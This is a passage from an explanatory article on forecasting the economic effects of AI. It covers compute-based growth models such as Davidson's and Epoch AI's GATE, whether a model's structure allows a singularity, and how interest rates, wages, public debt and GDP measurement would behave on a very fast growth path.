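Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately on each person's answers. In the median result, GDP was 8.6 percent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and half of the results lay between 3 and 19 percent. Only 3,259 people answered all five questions, and all other assumptions came from the model, including the generous supply of capital. The results show what people's beliefs about AI imply for the economy, but they aren't evidence that those beliefs are right.

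Running the model on each person's answers separately also avoids an easy mistake with expert surveys, which is to put the median answer to each question into the model. By a rough calculation, that would make GDP about 10 percent higher instead of 8.6 percent. The results differ because the inputs multiply one another, and someone who gives the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the next. A forecaster should therefore calculate an outcome for each respondent and take the median.

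### Models that start from computing power

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson tried to derive when AI would reach given capabilities rather than assume values for 2030. He assumed that AI can do more tasks as developers train it with more effective computing power. Investment in chips and better software increases that power, AI takes over tasks in production and research, and the extra output and research increase computing power further. His best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

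The dates in such a model depend mainly on two numbers. One is the computing power needed to train an AI that can do everything, for which Davidson's median estimate was 10^36 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The other, which he called the FLOP gap, is the ratio between that requirement and the smaller amount at which AI starts to significantly affect the economy.

Suppose the requirement is 10^36 operations and the gap is a factor of 10,000, so automation takes off at 10^32. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, report that training computation doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, or more than fourfold growth a year. Better software multiplies that by about 2.5, so this example assumes that effective computing power grows tenfold a year.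 On these assumptions, automation takes off in spring 2031 and is complete in spring 2035.

Multiplying the requirement by ten delays both dates by a year, and multiplying the gap by ten lengthens the transition by a year. Nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of a thousand. By one estimate, a human brain does about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, a trillion times fewer than Davidson's figure. If computing power grows more slowly, as it may once training runs become very expensive, the same uncertainty covers many more years.

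Epoch AI used Davidson's approach in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). In the model, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner also divides the available computing power between training better AI and running existing AI. Training determines which tasks AI can do, and the computing power used to run it determines how many "digital workers" can do them.

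That distinction affects the forecast dates, because a capable AI has little economic effect if there are few copies of it. With GATE's default values, the computing power available at the start of 2025 could have run only about 10,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks, compared with 3.6 billion people in the world's labour force. This figure is cautious because the default allows each digital worker about 30 times the computing power of a human brain.

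GATE projects very fast growth. Its launch announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), gives growth rates of two to 20 times the usual 3 percent during automation. Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do just 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it can do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. The default settings produced growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely.

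Three changes make the GATE model less optimistic: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors aren't sure that full automation is possible, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. The model's elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so these results already include weak links, though milder ones than Jones and Tonetti assume.

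The planner's investment is harder to believe. GATE's best plan for 2025 was to spend $25 trillion on AI, about a quarter of world output, when a $500 billion commitment to AI infrastructure was considered enormous. Accounting for doubts about full automation and the returns to research lowers the figure only to 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so large. They take it partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but say investors may also see something that isn't in the model.

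The second reading is safer for dating a forecast. A planner who knows what AI will be worth starts building immediately, so everything afterwards happens too early. I would put actual and announced spending into such a model for the first few years and let the planner choose only after that. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional on their assumptions, not as its own forecasts. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result holds. This check is worth doing routinely because the model has more than forty parameters, by one Epoch AI researcher's count.

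Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) also assumes that growing computing power automates increasingly complex tasks. It compares cases in which AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task a person can, within about five or 20 years with one in which it never does, because there are always more complex tasks that only people can do.

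| Model | Horizon | What machines take over | Feedback | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | To 2030 | Part of cognitive work | Higher GDP pays for more research, but AI's progress is an input | Up to 15.4% a year |
| Davidson | To full automation | Cognitive tasks, including research | Output and automated research both speed up AI | Main result is the speed of automation, about three years |
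| *GATE* | 80 years | Eventually all labour tasks | Output pays for chips and better AI; TFP is fixed | Up to about 60% a year |
| Korinek and Suh | Decades | All tasks, or all but a shrinking share | Output pays for more capital | Depends on whether automation is ever complete |

Giving each model an average growth rate puts such different models on one chart, but it hides when growth changes. O'Neill and colleagues do this for five published visions of AI, from modest growth to human extinction, with lines running to 2050. Their chart gives a fair idea of how much the visions disagree, but the timing can be badly wrong. Suppose output grows 2 percent a year from 2026 until 2040 and 20 percent a year for the next ten years. The average is about 9 percent, and a line drawn at that rate shows output in 2040 at 3.4 times its 2026 level when it should be 1.3 times.

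### How structure allows or excludes a singularity

The growth rates in the table aren't evidence of whether a singularity is likely, because whether a model produces one depends mostly on its equations rather than the numbers put into them. Korinek and colleagues state that their model can't generate one. When GDP rises by 1 percent in their model, research spending also rises by 1 percent, which eventually adds about 0.35 percent to the stock of ideas. Those ideas raise GDP by at most another 0.35 percent, which adds about 0.12 percent to ideas, and so on until the effect dies out. The new ideas also never improve AI, so any self-improvement has to be included in the assumed gain per task from the beginning.

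The model also limits how far output can rise, because AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers, and robots never take over the rest. Even if AI did all cognitive work at no cost, and investors supplied unlimited capital at an unchanged return, output could reach only about seven times its no-AI level. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robotics. That is a sensible place to stop, but it means they don't show what their equations imply for later years.

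If we extend the extreme scenario's curves past 2030 and, for simplicity, ignore unemployment and new ideas, growth peaks at about 22 percent in 2030, falls below 10 percent by the mid-2030s and is about 5 percent at the end of the decade. The 15 percent growth in the published scenario therefore comes from the steep part of an S-curve.

GATE excludes a singularity in another way, by holding TFP fixed. Machines can eventually do every task in the model, so capital and digital workers can multiply together, and growth becomes very fast before levelling off. According to the technical paper, letting AI raise TFP would often make growth hyperbolic. The model's planner adds up consumption over all future years, which doesn't work if consumption becomes infinite. This mathematical difficulty is part of the reason GATE leaves out the most discussed route to a singularity, and the paper acknowledges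 that the omission may make its estimates too low.

GATE can't represent an explosion confined to software either. Potlogea and Ho found that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent. A later simulation by Davidson and colleagues includes the feedback from research that GATE lacks, and it reaches a singularity within six years.

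In Korinek and Suh's approach, the outcome depends on how many very complex tasks there are, which nobody can observe yet. Suppose the complexity that machines can handle doubles every year. If the share of tasks beyond any given complexity falls by 1.7 percent with each doubling, machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and people always have some left. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over tasks at this rate since 1950. But the historical record would look much the same if the most complex task were 20 doublings beyond what machines can handle now. Machines would then take over the last human task in 20 years, whereas in the first case people would still have about 70 percent of their present tasks.

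Before quoting a growth rate from any such model, a forecaster should check whether its equations allow output to be invested in better AI, whether better AI speeds up research, and whether some tasks always require people. If these assumptions rule out a singularity, the model's failure to produce one isn't evidence against it. Similarly, a model that includes every feedback loop and no scarcity will produce a singularity for almost any inputs, so that result isn't evidence for one.

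### Running a path close to its singularity

A model that does allow a singularity is hard to simulate accurately as it approaches one. Take the hyperbolic path from the first section, on which growth starts at 2 percent a year, rises with the square root of output and becomes infinite in year 100. In the exact solution, growth passes 30 percent after 93.3 years. In a spreadsheet with one row per year, it passes 30 percent only in year 98. The spreadsheet also continues through year 100 without a singularity, with output at 500 times its starting level and growth at 45 percent.

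The delay arises because each row applies the growth rate from the start of the year to the whole year, even though growth speeds up during the year. With monthly rows, growth crosses 30 percent after 93.7 years, which is close enough for most purposes. A simple rule is to keep each step short enough that output rises by no more than 1 percent. At 2 percent growth that allows steps of six months, and at 30 percent it requires steps of about 12 days. The forecaster can check the result by halving the step and running the model again. If the crossing date hardly moves, the step is short enough.

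For this particular equation, tracking one divided by the growth rate, as in the first section, gives the right answer even with annual rows.

A shorter step only brings the simulation closer to infinity, so the simulation also needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping when growth passes 30 percent is reasonable if the forecaster doesn't know what would limit the economy after that. The forecast then gives a date, which is much more useful to a reader than a level of output. On the example path, growth passes 10 percent in year 80, 30 percent in year 93 and 100 percent in year 98. These dates are fairly close together, but between the first and the last, output rises from 25 to 2,500 times its starting level.

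The alternative is to add physical ceilings and let the simulation continue, as GATE does. By default, chips can become at most 100,000 times as efficient, and software 10,000 times. The heat that computers give off limits the world's total computing power. Progress in chips and software slows as each nears its ceiling, with a speed proportional to the share of the factors of ten that remains. Once chips have become a thousand times as efficient, two of their five factors of ten remain, so progress runs at 40 percent of its normal speed.

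Such a ceiling can change the whole forecast, not just the last few years of a simulation. The next table shows the example path with a ceiling applied directly to output. In the middle column, output follows the original equation until it reaches the ceiling, then stops growing. In the last column, growth slows gradually according to GATE's rule.

| Ceiling on output, compared with the start | Growth just before an abrupt stop | Peak growth with a gradual slowdown |
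|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 63% | 7% |
| 10,000 times | 200% | 16% |
| 100,000 times | 632% | 40% |

With a gradual slowdown, two of the three ceilings prevent explosive growth, and with the third, growth passes 30 percent after about 121 years instead of 93. The slowdown begins on the first day of the simulation, when output is far below any physical limit, and there is little reason to think real limits work that way. A shortage of land or energy would probably have no effect for decades and then a large one.

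A forecaster who adds a ceiling should therefore name the resource that sets it, model both an abrupt and a gradual approach to it, and report the threshold date for each. If the two dates differ by decades, as they do here, the forecast depends more on which approach is assumed than on anything about AI.

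## Making interest rates, wages and public debt fit the growth path

Suppose a forecaster takes an official projection, raises output growth to 15 percent a year, as in the extreme scenario for 2030, and changes nothing else. The government still borrows at about 2 percent above inflation, workers earn the same share of income, and tax receipts rise in step with GDP. These assumptions come from a model with growth near 2 percent, and much faster growth would probably change all of them. Keeping them can reverse the conclusion about whether public debt rises or falls relative to GDP. At unchanged interest rates, ten years of 15 percent growth would cut US public debt from about 101 percent of GDP to 46 percent. If interest rates rose as standard theory predicts, the ratio could increase instead.

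### The real interest rate and growth

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Economists usually relate it to growth with the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = ρ + θ × g

Here g is the growth of consumption per person and ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra weight people give to the present. θ (theta) measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar, and if θ is 1.5, about a third as much. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and many would rather borrow, so borrowers have to offer a high rate to find lenders.

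With impatience at 1 percent a year and growth at 2 percent, the rule gives a real interest rate of 3 percent if θ is 1 and 4 percent if θ is 1.5. At 15 percent growth, the rates are 16 and 23.5 percent. Economists disagree about θ, and the usual range is about 0.5 to 5. That range gives rates from 2 to 11 percent at 2 percent growth, and from 8.5 to 76 percent at 15 percent growth.

The rule uses growth in consumption, which can differ widely from growth in GDP during an investment boom. If GDP grows by 15 percent in a year while investment rises from 20 to 40 percent of GDP, consumption falls by about 14 percent. A forecaster therefore has to subtract investment from GDP before applying the rule.

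The interest rate also has to match the return on machines. In the earlier example of machines that make machines, the economy grew by 20 percent a year by investing a quarter of its output. An investor in that economy earns 95 percent a year, since each machine produces output equal to its own value each year and loses 5 percent of that value to wear. At that return and a θ of 1.5, people would want their consumption to grow by 63 percent a year, and they would have to invest about two thirds of output to do so. A forecaster therefore can't choose the growth rate, the investment share and the return on capital independently.

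### What long-term rates imply about expectations

If the theory is right, long-term interest rates partly reflect whether investors expect a singularity. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider AI that either raises world growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. With θ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent, growth of 30 percent implies a real rate of 31 percent. The prospect of extinction raises rates too, because people save less when they may not live to spend the savings. A 1 percent annual chance of extinction adds about 1 point to the real rate, just as greater impatience would. A forecaster therefore can't infer from high rates alone whether investors expect rapid growth or extinction.

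Chow and colleagues find evidence that growth and real interest rates move together. They use inflation-linked bonds, so they don't have to guess what inflation investors expected. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates preceded faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries show a similar link between expected growth and real rates. None of these countries has come near 30 percent growth, so applying the relation to a singularity is a large extrapolation.

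In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen since. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks this means markets don't confidently expect growth above 10 percent any time soon, but that it would be hard to tell if they expected 5 percent.

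Even a huge acceleration would also be hard to detect in interest rates if investors thought it unlikely. Suppose growth is certain to be 2 percent for ten years and may then jump to 15 percent for the next 20. With θ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent, the 30-year real rate is 3.0 percent if investors are sure there will be no jump and 11.7 percent if they are sure there will be one. If they give the jump a 10 percent chance, the rate is only 3.3 percent, and if they give it a 50 percent chance, the rate is only 5.1 percent.

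The effect is so small because a bond's payment is worth almost nothing to people who have become 25 times as rich. A 10 percent chance of that future lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 10 percent, which adds about a third of a percentage point to its annual yield. A 10 percent chance of infinite output, or of extinction, would lower the price only slightly more. If the 30-year rate would have been 2 percent without AI, the 2.75 percent in March would be consistent with about a 20 percent chance of infinite output or extinction. This is only an illustration, because nobody can observe what the rate would have been without AI. But it shows that present rates are poor evidence against a scenario with a probability of 10 percent.

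### How bonds have responded to AI news

The reaction of bond yields to news about AI is also evidence of what investors believe. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, whereas the simplest theory predicts that good news about AI raises them. They stayed lower for about six weeks.

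Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer or further away. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that brought the date closer. This result holds if any single release is dropped. It also holds after correcting for the many maturities tested, when yields are measured over the 15 trading days before and after each release. The evidence is weaker over 30 days.

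The standard model, with θ at 2, implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth would add up to almost 1.5 points, about three quarters of normal US growth. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

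Safe interest rates could fall during an AI boom if the gains are unequal. The Ramsey rule then applies to the people who buy safe bonds, whose prospects may be quite different from the average. If they expect their own consumption to fall by 1 percent a year while the economy booms, a θ of 1.5 gives a real rate of −0.5 percent. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca that works this out in a full model. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent, so a company might still find capital expensive while the government borrows cheaply.

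Other explanations don't require anyone to become poorer. AI may enrich households that save most of their gains, which would increase the supply of savings. It may also make government debt safer by improving the public finances, although Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the price of insurance against a US default. The type of release may also matter. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields fall when companies release closed models and rise when they release models that anyone can download.

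Longer trends don't settle the question. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would remain once temporary disturbances had faded. US estimates of this rate have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. AI news doesn't seem to explain the rise, because the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government deficits explains about a fifth of it, and most of the rise is still unexplained. This method could miss the effect of companies gradually borrowing more to build data centres, which Halperin thinks is probably raising rates already.

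Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who expects AI to raise the natural rate by increasing investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, its chair, argues that AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates for some time. Warsh's argument is mainly about inflation over the next few years, so it has little bearing on real rates after decades of very fast growth.

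Investors may also fail to see a singularity coming. Chow and colleagues note that rates would still rise if households were short-sighted, as long as financial markets were not. But technology companies and bond investors seem to be acting on different expectations. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest roughly double that in 2026. They argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match.

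Finally, the Ramsey rule may overstate how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. Chow and colleagues accept that if growth keeps bringing new goods that people want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich they become, and rates need not rise. The same could happen if people care only about their consumption relative to everyone else's.

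A forecast of fast growth should therefore use more than one interest rate. Two versions would be sensible, one in which the real rate rises with growth and another in which the government's borrowing rate stays near its present level because the gains are unequal. Wages and profits in the second version also have to reflect that inequality.

### When wages rise and when they fall

Average wages equal output per worker times the labour share, so they rise if output per worker grows faster than the labour share shrinks. If output per worker rises a hundredfold while the labour share falls from 60 to 3 percent, average wages still rise fivefold.

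In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the labour share is 45.2 percent instead of 60. Total wages are therefore 1.324 × 45.2 / 60 = 0.997 times their no-AI level, almost the same even though the economy is about a third larger. Unemployment is 11.9 percent instead of 3.8, so fewer people share nearly the same total, and those with jobs earn about 9 percent more on average.

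Whether wages rise in the long run depends on how machines affect the tools and resources that people work with. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have different skills from existing workers, the two groups complement each other and the existing workers' total wages rise. If their skills are identical, wages stay the same once investors have supplied enough equipment for everyone. By this reasoning, wages rise quickly with output if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, even as labour's share of income falls to zero.

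Wages can fall if robots compete with people for capital. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two ways of producing: robots working alone, and people working with equipment. As robots improve, investors put more money into robots and less into equipment for people, until both earn the same return. Wages then grow at

growth of technology that helps people − α / (1 − α) × growth of robot efficiency

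where α is the exponent on equipment in the human sector. If α is one third, each 1 percent improvement in robots lowers wages by half a percent. Suppose the technology that helps people improves by 2 percent a year. Wages rise as long as robots improve by less than 4 percent a year. If robots improve by 10 percent, wages fall by 3 percent a year and are 26 percent lower after ten years, although output grows rapidly.

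Scarce land has a similar effect. If machines are perfect substitutes for people and landowners receive 5 percent of income, a tenfold increase in the combined workforce of people and machines cuts wages by about 11 percent, unless better technology offsets the loss. But people may keep paying for human childcare, sport or religious services after machines can do everything. Trammell and Korinek point out that economic theory doesn't determine what such services will cost relative to other things.

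A forecast should take the labour share and the growth path from the same task model. Combining a fast growth path from one model with a stable labour share from another gives wages that are consistent with neither model.

### Why fast growth may not erase public debt

Public debt as a percentage of GDP follows a simple equation:

debt next year = debt this year × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

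In this equation, r is the average interest rate the government pays and g is now the growth of GDP. Either both include inflation or neither does. The primary deficit is government spending excluding interest, minus revenue.

CBO projects that US federal debt held by the public will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036 and, in its long-term projection, to 175 percent in 2056. The 2026 deficit is 5.8 percent of GDP, made up of a primary deficit of 2.6 percent and interest payments of 3.2 percent. Dividing interest payments by the debt gives an average interest rate of about 3.2 percent, below nominal GDP growth of around 3.9 percent. The same calculation for 2036 gives about 3.8 percent, almost as high as growth.

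A simplified version with the interest rate equal to the growth rate and a primary deficit of 2.5 percent of GDP gives debt of 176 percent of GDP in 2056, almost the same as CBO's figure. The first row of the table below shows this version, and the other rows raise real growth to 15 percent for ten years. In the third column, all debt immediately pays the new interest rate. In the last column, the existing debt carries a fixed real rate of 2 percent, and the government refinances a sixth of what remains each year.

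| Real growth | Real interest rate on new debt | Debt after ten years, all at the new rate | Debt after ten years, old debt at fixed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 126% of GDP | 126% of GDP |
| 15% | 2% | 46% | 46% |
| 15% | 16% (θ = 1) | 136% | 91% |
| 15% | 23.5% (θ = 1.5) | 241% | 133% |

The second row is the careless forecast from the beginning of this section. In the third row, interest rates slightly exceed growth, and the boom leaves debt a little higher than it would have been without one. With θ at 1.5, the debt ratio more than doubles. These results depend on the gap between r and g, which faster growth never narrows under the Ramsey rule when θ is 1 or more.

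If the debt was issued at fixed rates, the government keeps paying the old rate while its tax base grows, so in the third row debt falls to 91 percent of GDP instead of rising to 136. Bondholders bear the cost. If the real rate jumps from 2 to 16 percent, a bond that makes a single payment in ten years loses 72 percent of its value, so the forecast should also allow for losses at banks and pension funds that hold such bonds.

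The protection works only if growth comes as a surprise. If investors foresee it, they demand higher rates on new debt before the growth arrives. With debt at 101 percent of GDP, each additional percentage point on the average interest rate adds about 1 percent of GDP to annual interest payments. A government could therefore face a debt problem several years before the growth that is expected to ease it.

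The table also holds the primary deficit constant, which may be too pessimistic. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), calculate that an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would keep US debt near 124 percent of GDP in 2055, compared with 172 percent in the baseline they use, even if real rates rise about one for one with growth. The debt ratio is lower because revenue rises with incomes while most spending doesn't. By their reading of CBO's rules of thumb, when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, mandatory spending falls by only about eight cents.

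Federal spending other than interest is about 20.1 percent of GDP and revenue 17.5 percent, which leaves a primary deficit of 2.6 percent. If GDP and revenue grew by 15 percent a year and this spending by only 2 percent, the deficit would become a surplus of 1.7 percent within two years. But government salaries and the cost of care would probably rise with incomes, and voters would be unlikely to accept public services that shrank so fast relative to the rest of the economy. Kung and colleagues also warn that Congress might cut taxes, as it did in 2001 and 2003 after the surpluses of the late 1990s.

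### When tax receipts lag behind output

Revenue keeps up with GDP only if the kinds of income that make up GDP are taxed at similar rates. The OBR calculates that, over its long-run projection, Britain will tax wages and salaries at an average of 46 percent and profits at 27 percent. The government therefore loses 19 pence of revenue for each pound of income that moves from wages to profits.

To illustrate the risk from AI, the OBR assumes that wages and salaries fall from 40 percent of GDP in 2030-31 to 20 percent in 2075-76, with the path of GDP unchanged. Each pound moved out of wages reduces tax revenue by 19 pence, so moving 20 percent of GDP reduces revenue by 3.8 percent of GDP. Total tax falls from about 38 percent of GDP to under 35. The OBR calls the scenario highly stylised and says its fall in wages is near the upper end of published scenarios. Britain's labour share has been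 stable since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread.

With GDP growing at the OBR's average of about 1.5 percent a year, output nearly doubles over those 45 years while the wage share halves, so total real wages end up about where they began. If the annual revenue loss grows evenly from zero to 3.8 percent of GDP, and interest rates equal the GDP growth rate, the loss adds about 85 percent of GDP to public debt by 2075-76.

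Faster growth would offset some of this. GDP would have to be about 11 percent higher in 2075-76 to bring in the same real revenue as in the baseline. The effect in the extreme scenario can be roughly estimated using British tax rates. The labour share falls by 14.8 points, which would reduce receipts by 2.8 percent of GDP. With GDP 32 percent higher, receipts would still be about 23 percent higher, but that is well short of what a government would need if its spending kept pace with output.

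The shortfall could be larger or smaller than these sums imply. The OBR notes that profits from AI might accrue abroad or in forms that are hard to tax, and that the government might have to spend more on unemployment and retraining. AI might also make public services cheaper. Governments would almost certainly change tax rates over 45 years too, so forecasters projecting debt on a fast growth path should state separately their assumptions about taxes on profits and about public spending.

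## Measuring output when prices and products change very fast

Every growth rate so far has referred to real GDP, which is GDP adjusted for inflation. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in output of many products, weighted by their prices. The choice of prices hardly matters when growth is 2 percent, but in a singularity it could determine whether the same events count as 2 percent growth or 2,000 percent.

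### One product, four answers

Statisticians compare output in two years by valuing both years' quantities at the same prices. Using the earlier year's prices gives a Laspeyres index, and using the later year's gives a Paasche index. Suppose half of all spending goes on products whose quantity rises 4 percent in a year and whose price falls just enough to keep spending on them the same, while the prices and quantities of everything else don't change. Output then grows by 2.00 percent at the old prices and by 1.96 percent at the new ones.

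Suppose a product that accounts for 2 percent of spending becomes 1,000 times more plentiful and 1,000 times cheaper, and nothing else changes. Out of every $100, people still spend $2 on it, but that $2 buys what used to cost $2,000.

- At the old prices, output rises from $100 to $2,098, or about 21-fold.
- At the new prices, the original amount of the product was worth only a fifth of a cent, so output rises from $98.002 to $100, or 2 percent.
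- The geometric mean of these two results, called the Fisher index, is the square root of 20.98 × 1.0204. Output rises about 4.6-fold.
- If statisticians update the prices continuously and the product's share stays at 2 percent, each 1 percent rise in its quantity adds 0.02 percent to output. The total rise is 1,000^0.02, or about 15 percent.

The last method, which multiplies many short comparisons together, is called chaining. Using the old prices gives such a high figure because it counts the thousandth unit of a good as worth as much as the first. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines somebody turning the oceans into orange juice. Measured at the old price of juice, this would count as an economic explosion, even though people would gain only free orange juice.

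### What official figures would show

According to its *Estimating Methods*, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates GDP using a Fisher index with prices from two adjacent years, and chains the annual changes. Before 1996, it applied one base year's prices to long periods, which tended to overstate growth after the base year and understate it before. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a chapter of the international handbook on national accounts, also recommends annual chaining. It also accepts a chained Laspeyres index, which is quicker to produce because it doesn't need the current year's weights.

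With annual chaining, the result depends on how long the change takes. The table shows what both formulas give for the thousandfold example when the change is spread evenly over periods of different lengths.

| Time the change takes | Total rise in output, chained Fisher | Total rise in output, chained Laspeyres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 363% | 1,998% |
| 2 years | 64% | 160% |
| 5 years | 20% | 34% |
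| 10 years | 16% | 22% |
| 20 years | 15% | 18% |

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth (2021) argues that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least, and that it would look smooth even after a huge jump in AI. The bottom rows support him, since a thousandfold improvement spread over ten years adds only about 1.5 percent a year. But his argument about a jump relies on valuing the whole period at the prices after the jump, and a reader objects in the replies that most statistical offices now chain their figures. The top row shows that with annual chaining, a sudden jump in a product people already buy would be very visible.

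Measured growth might even look too large. In the earlier two-task example, making one task 100 times as plentiful almost doubled output at an elasticity of 0.5. Continuous chaining would give the same answer, but if the whole change happened between one year and the next, the annual Fisher formula would give a sevenfold rise. A forecaster comparing a model with official data should therefore first run the model's prices and quantities through the official formula.

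The phrase "30 percent growth" has the same ambiguity. Suppose half of spending goes on products whose quantity rises 60 percent a year while their prices fall just enough to keep spending on them constant, and nothing changes for the other half. Annual growth is 30 percent with a Laspeyres index, 26 percent with a Fisher index and 23 percent with a Paasche index. After ten years of chaining, output is 14, 10 or 8 times its starting level. Only the Laspeyres figure reaches the usual threshold for explosive growth, so forecasters who use that threshold have to name the index.

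Another mistake is to calculate an industry's share of the economy by dividing its real output by real GDP, instead of using actual spending. BEA warns that chained amounts don't add up to the total. In the thousandfold example, the product would make up 95 percent of output at the old prices, although people spend 2 percent of their money on it.

### Products with no earlier price

A new product has no price from the previous year, so statisticians normally start tracking it at the first price they observe. This treats buyers as if they valued the product at exactly what they paid. Chaining year-to-year comparisons helps afterwards, because neighbouring years have more products in common than distant ones, but it can't recover the gain from the product's arrival.

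That gain can be large. Suppose a new product takes 1 percent of total spending in its first year, and demand for it would fall to zero only at five times its price. If the demand curve is a straight line, the average unit is worth three times its price to the buyer. Buyers therefore gain 2 percent of total spending beyond what they pay, and real GDP leaves this out. With five such products in a year, real GDP would omit a gain worth 10 percent of total spending.

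If the product had started at five times the price and become cheaper gradually, chaining would have captured most of the gain. A commenter on Wentworth's post makes this point with a pill that adds 30 healthy years of life. The pill would raise GDP a great deal if it started out expensive and its price fell slowly, but if it were cheap from the first day, it would add little and could even lower measured output by putting much of the health sector out of work. Software tends to be cheap from the start because copying it costs almost nothing.

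*GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding to GDP an estimate of what services that stay free are worth to users. The estimate comes from experiments in which people choose between keeping a service and receiving money. The choices have real consequences, so participants have a reason to answer honestly. The method has been applied to Facebook and smartphone cameras. Brynjolfsson (2025), presenting the same work, also describes a way to calculate the minimum that a new product must have added to growth. The experiments are promising for a few important services, but it would be hard to run enough of them if thousands of new products arrived every year.

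Work that people do for themselves is also mostly outside GDP, which counts the full price of a restaurant meal but only the bought ingredients of a home-cooked one. AI could let people do for themselves a lot of work they now pay for. If a family that paid an accountant $300 starts doing its tax return with an AI subscription it already has, measured output falls by $300, even though the return still gets done. GDP recovers as the family spends the money on something else and the accountant finds other work, but it never includes the tax return. Korinek and colleagues leave AI's use in household production out of their scenarios, so even the 15 percent growth in those scenarios excludes it.

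### How new products can slow measured growth

Better surveys would in principle fix these gaps, but Trammell's main objection to real GDP would remain even if statisticians knew every price and every buyer's valuation.

Chained GDP consistently measures the benefit people get from consumption only if everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy the same mix of goods as poorer people, just more of it. Most growth models, including the task models in earlier sections, assume such tastes, which economists call homothetic. But people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, and the benefit they can get from any one product is limited.

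Trammell gives the example of an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5 percent a year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on music, so GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. They have as much food as they would have had without music, and they have music as well, yet measured growth is lower. If the quartets later disappear, real GDP falls. The country then has as much food as one that never had quartets, but a lower recorded GDP.

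This resembles Baumol's cost disease, but that usually depends on work that machines can't do well. In Trammell's version, machines may do everything, and growth slows because they also make new things possible.

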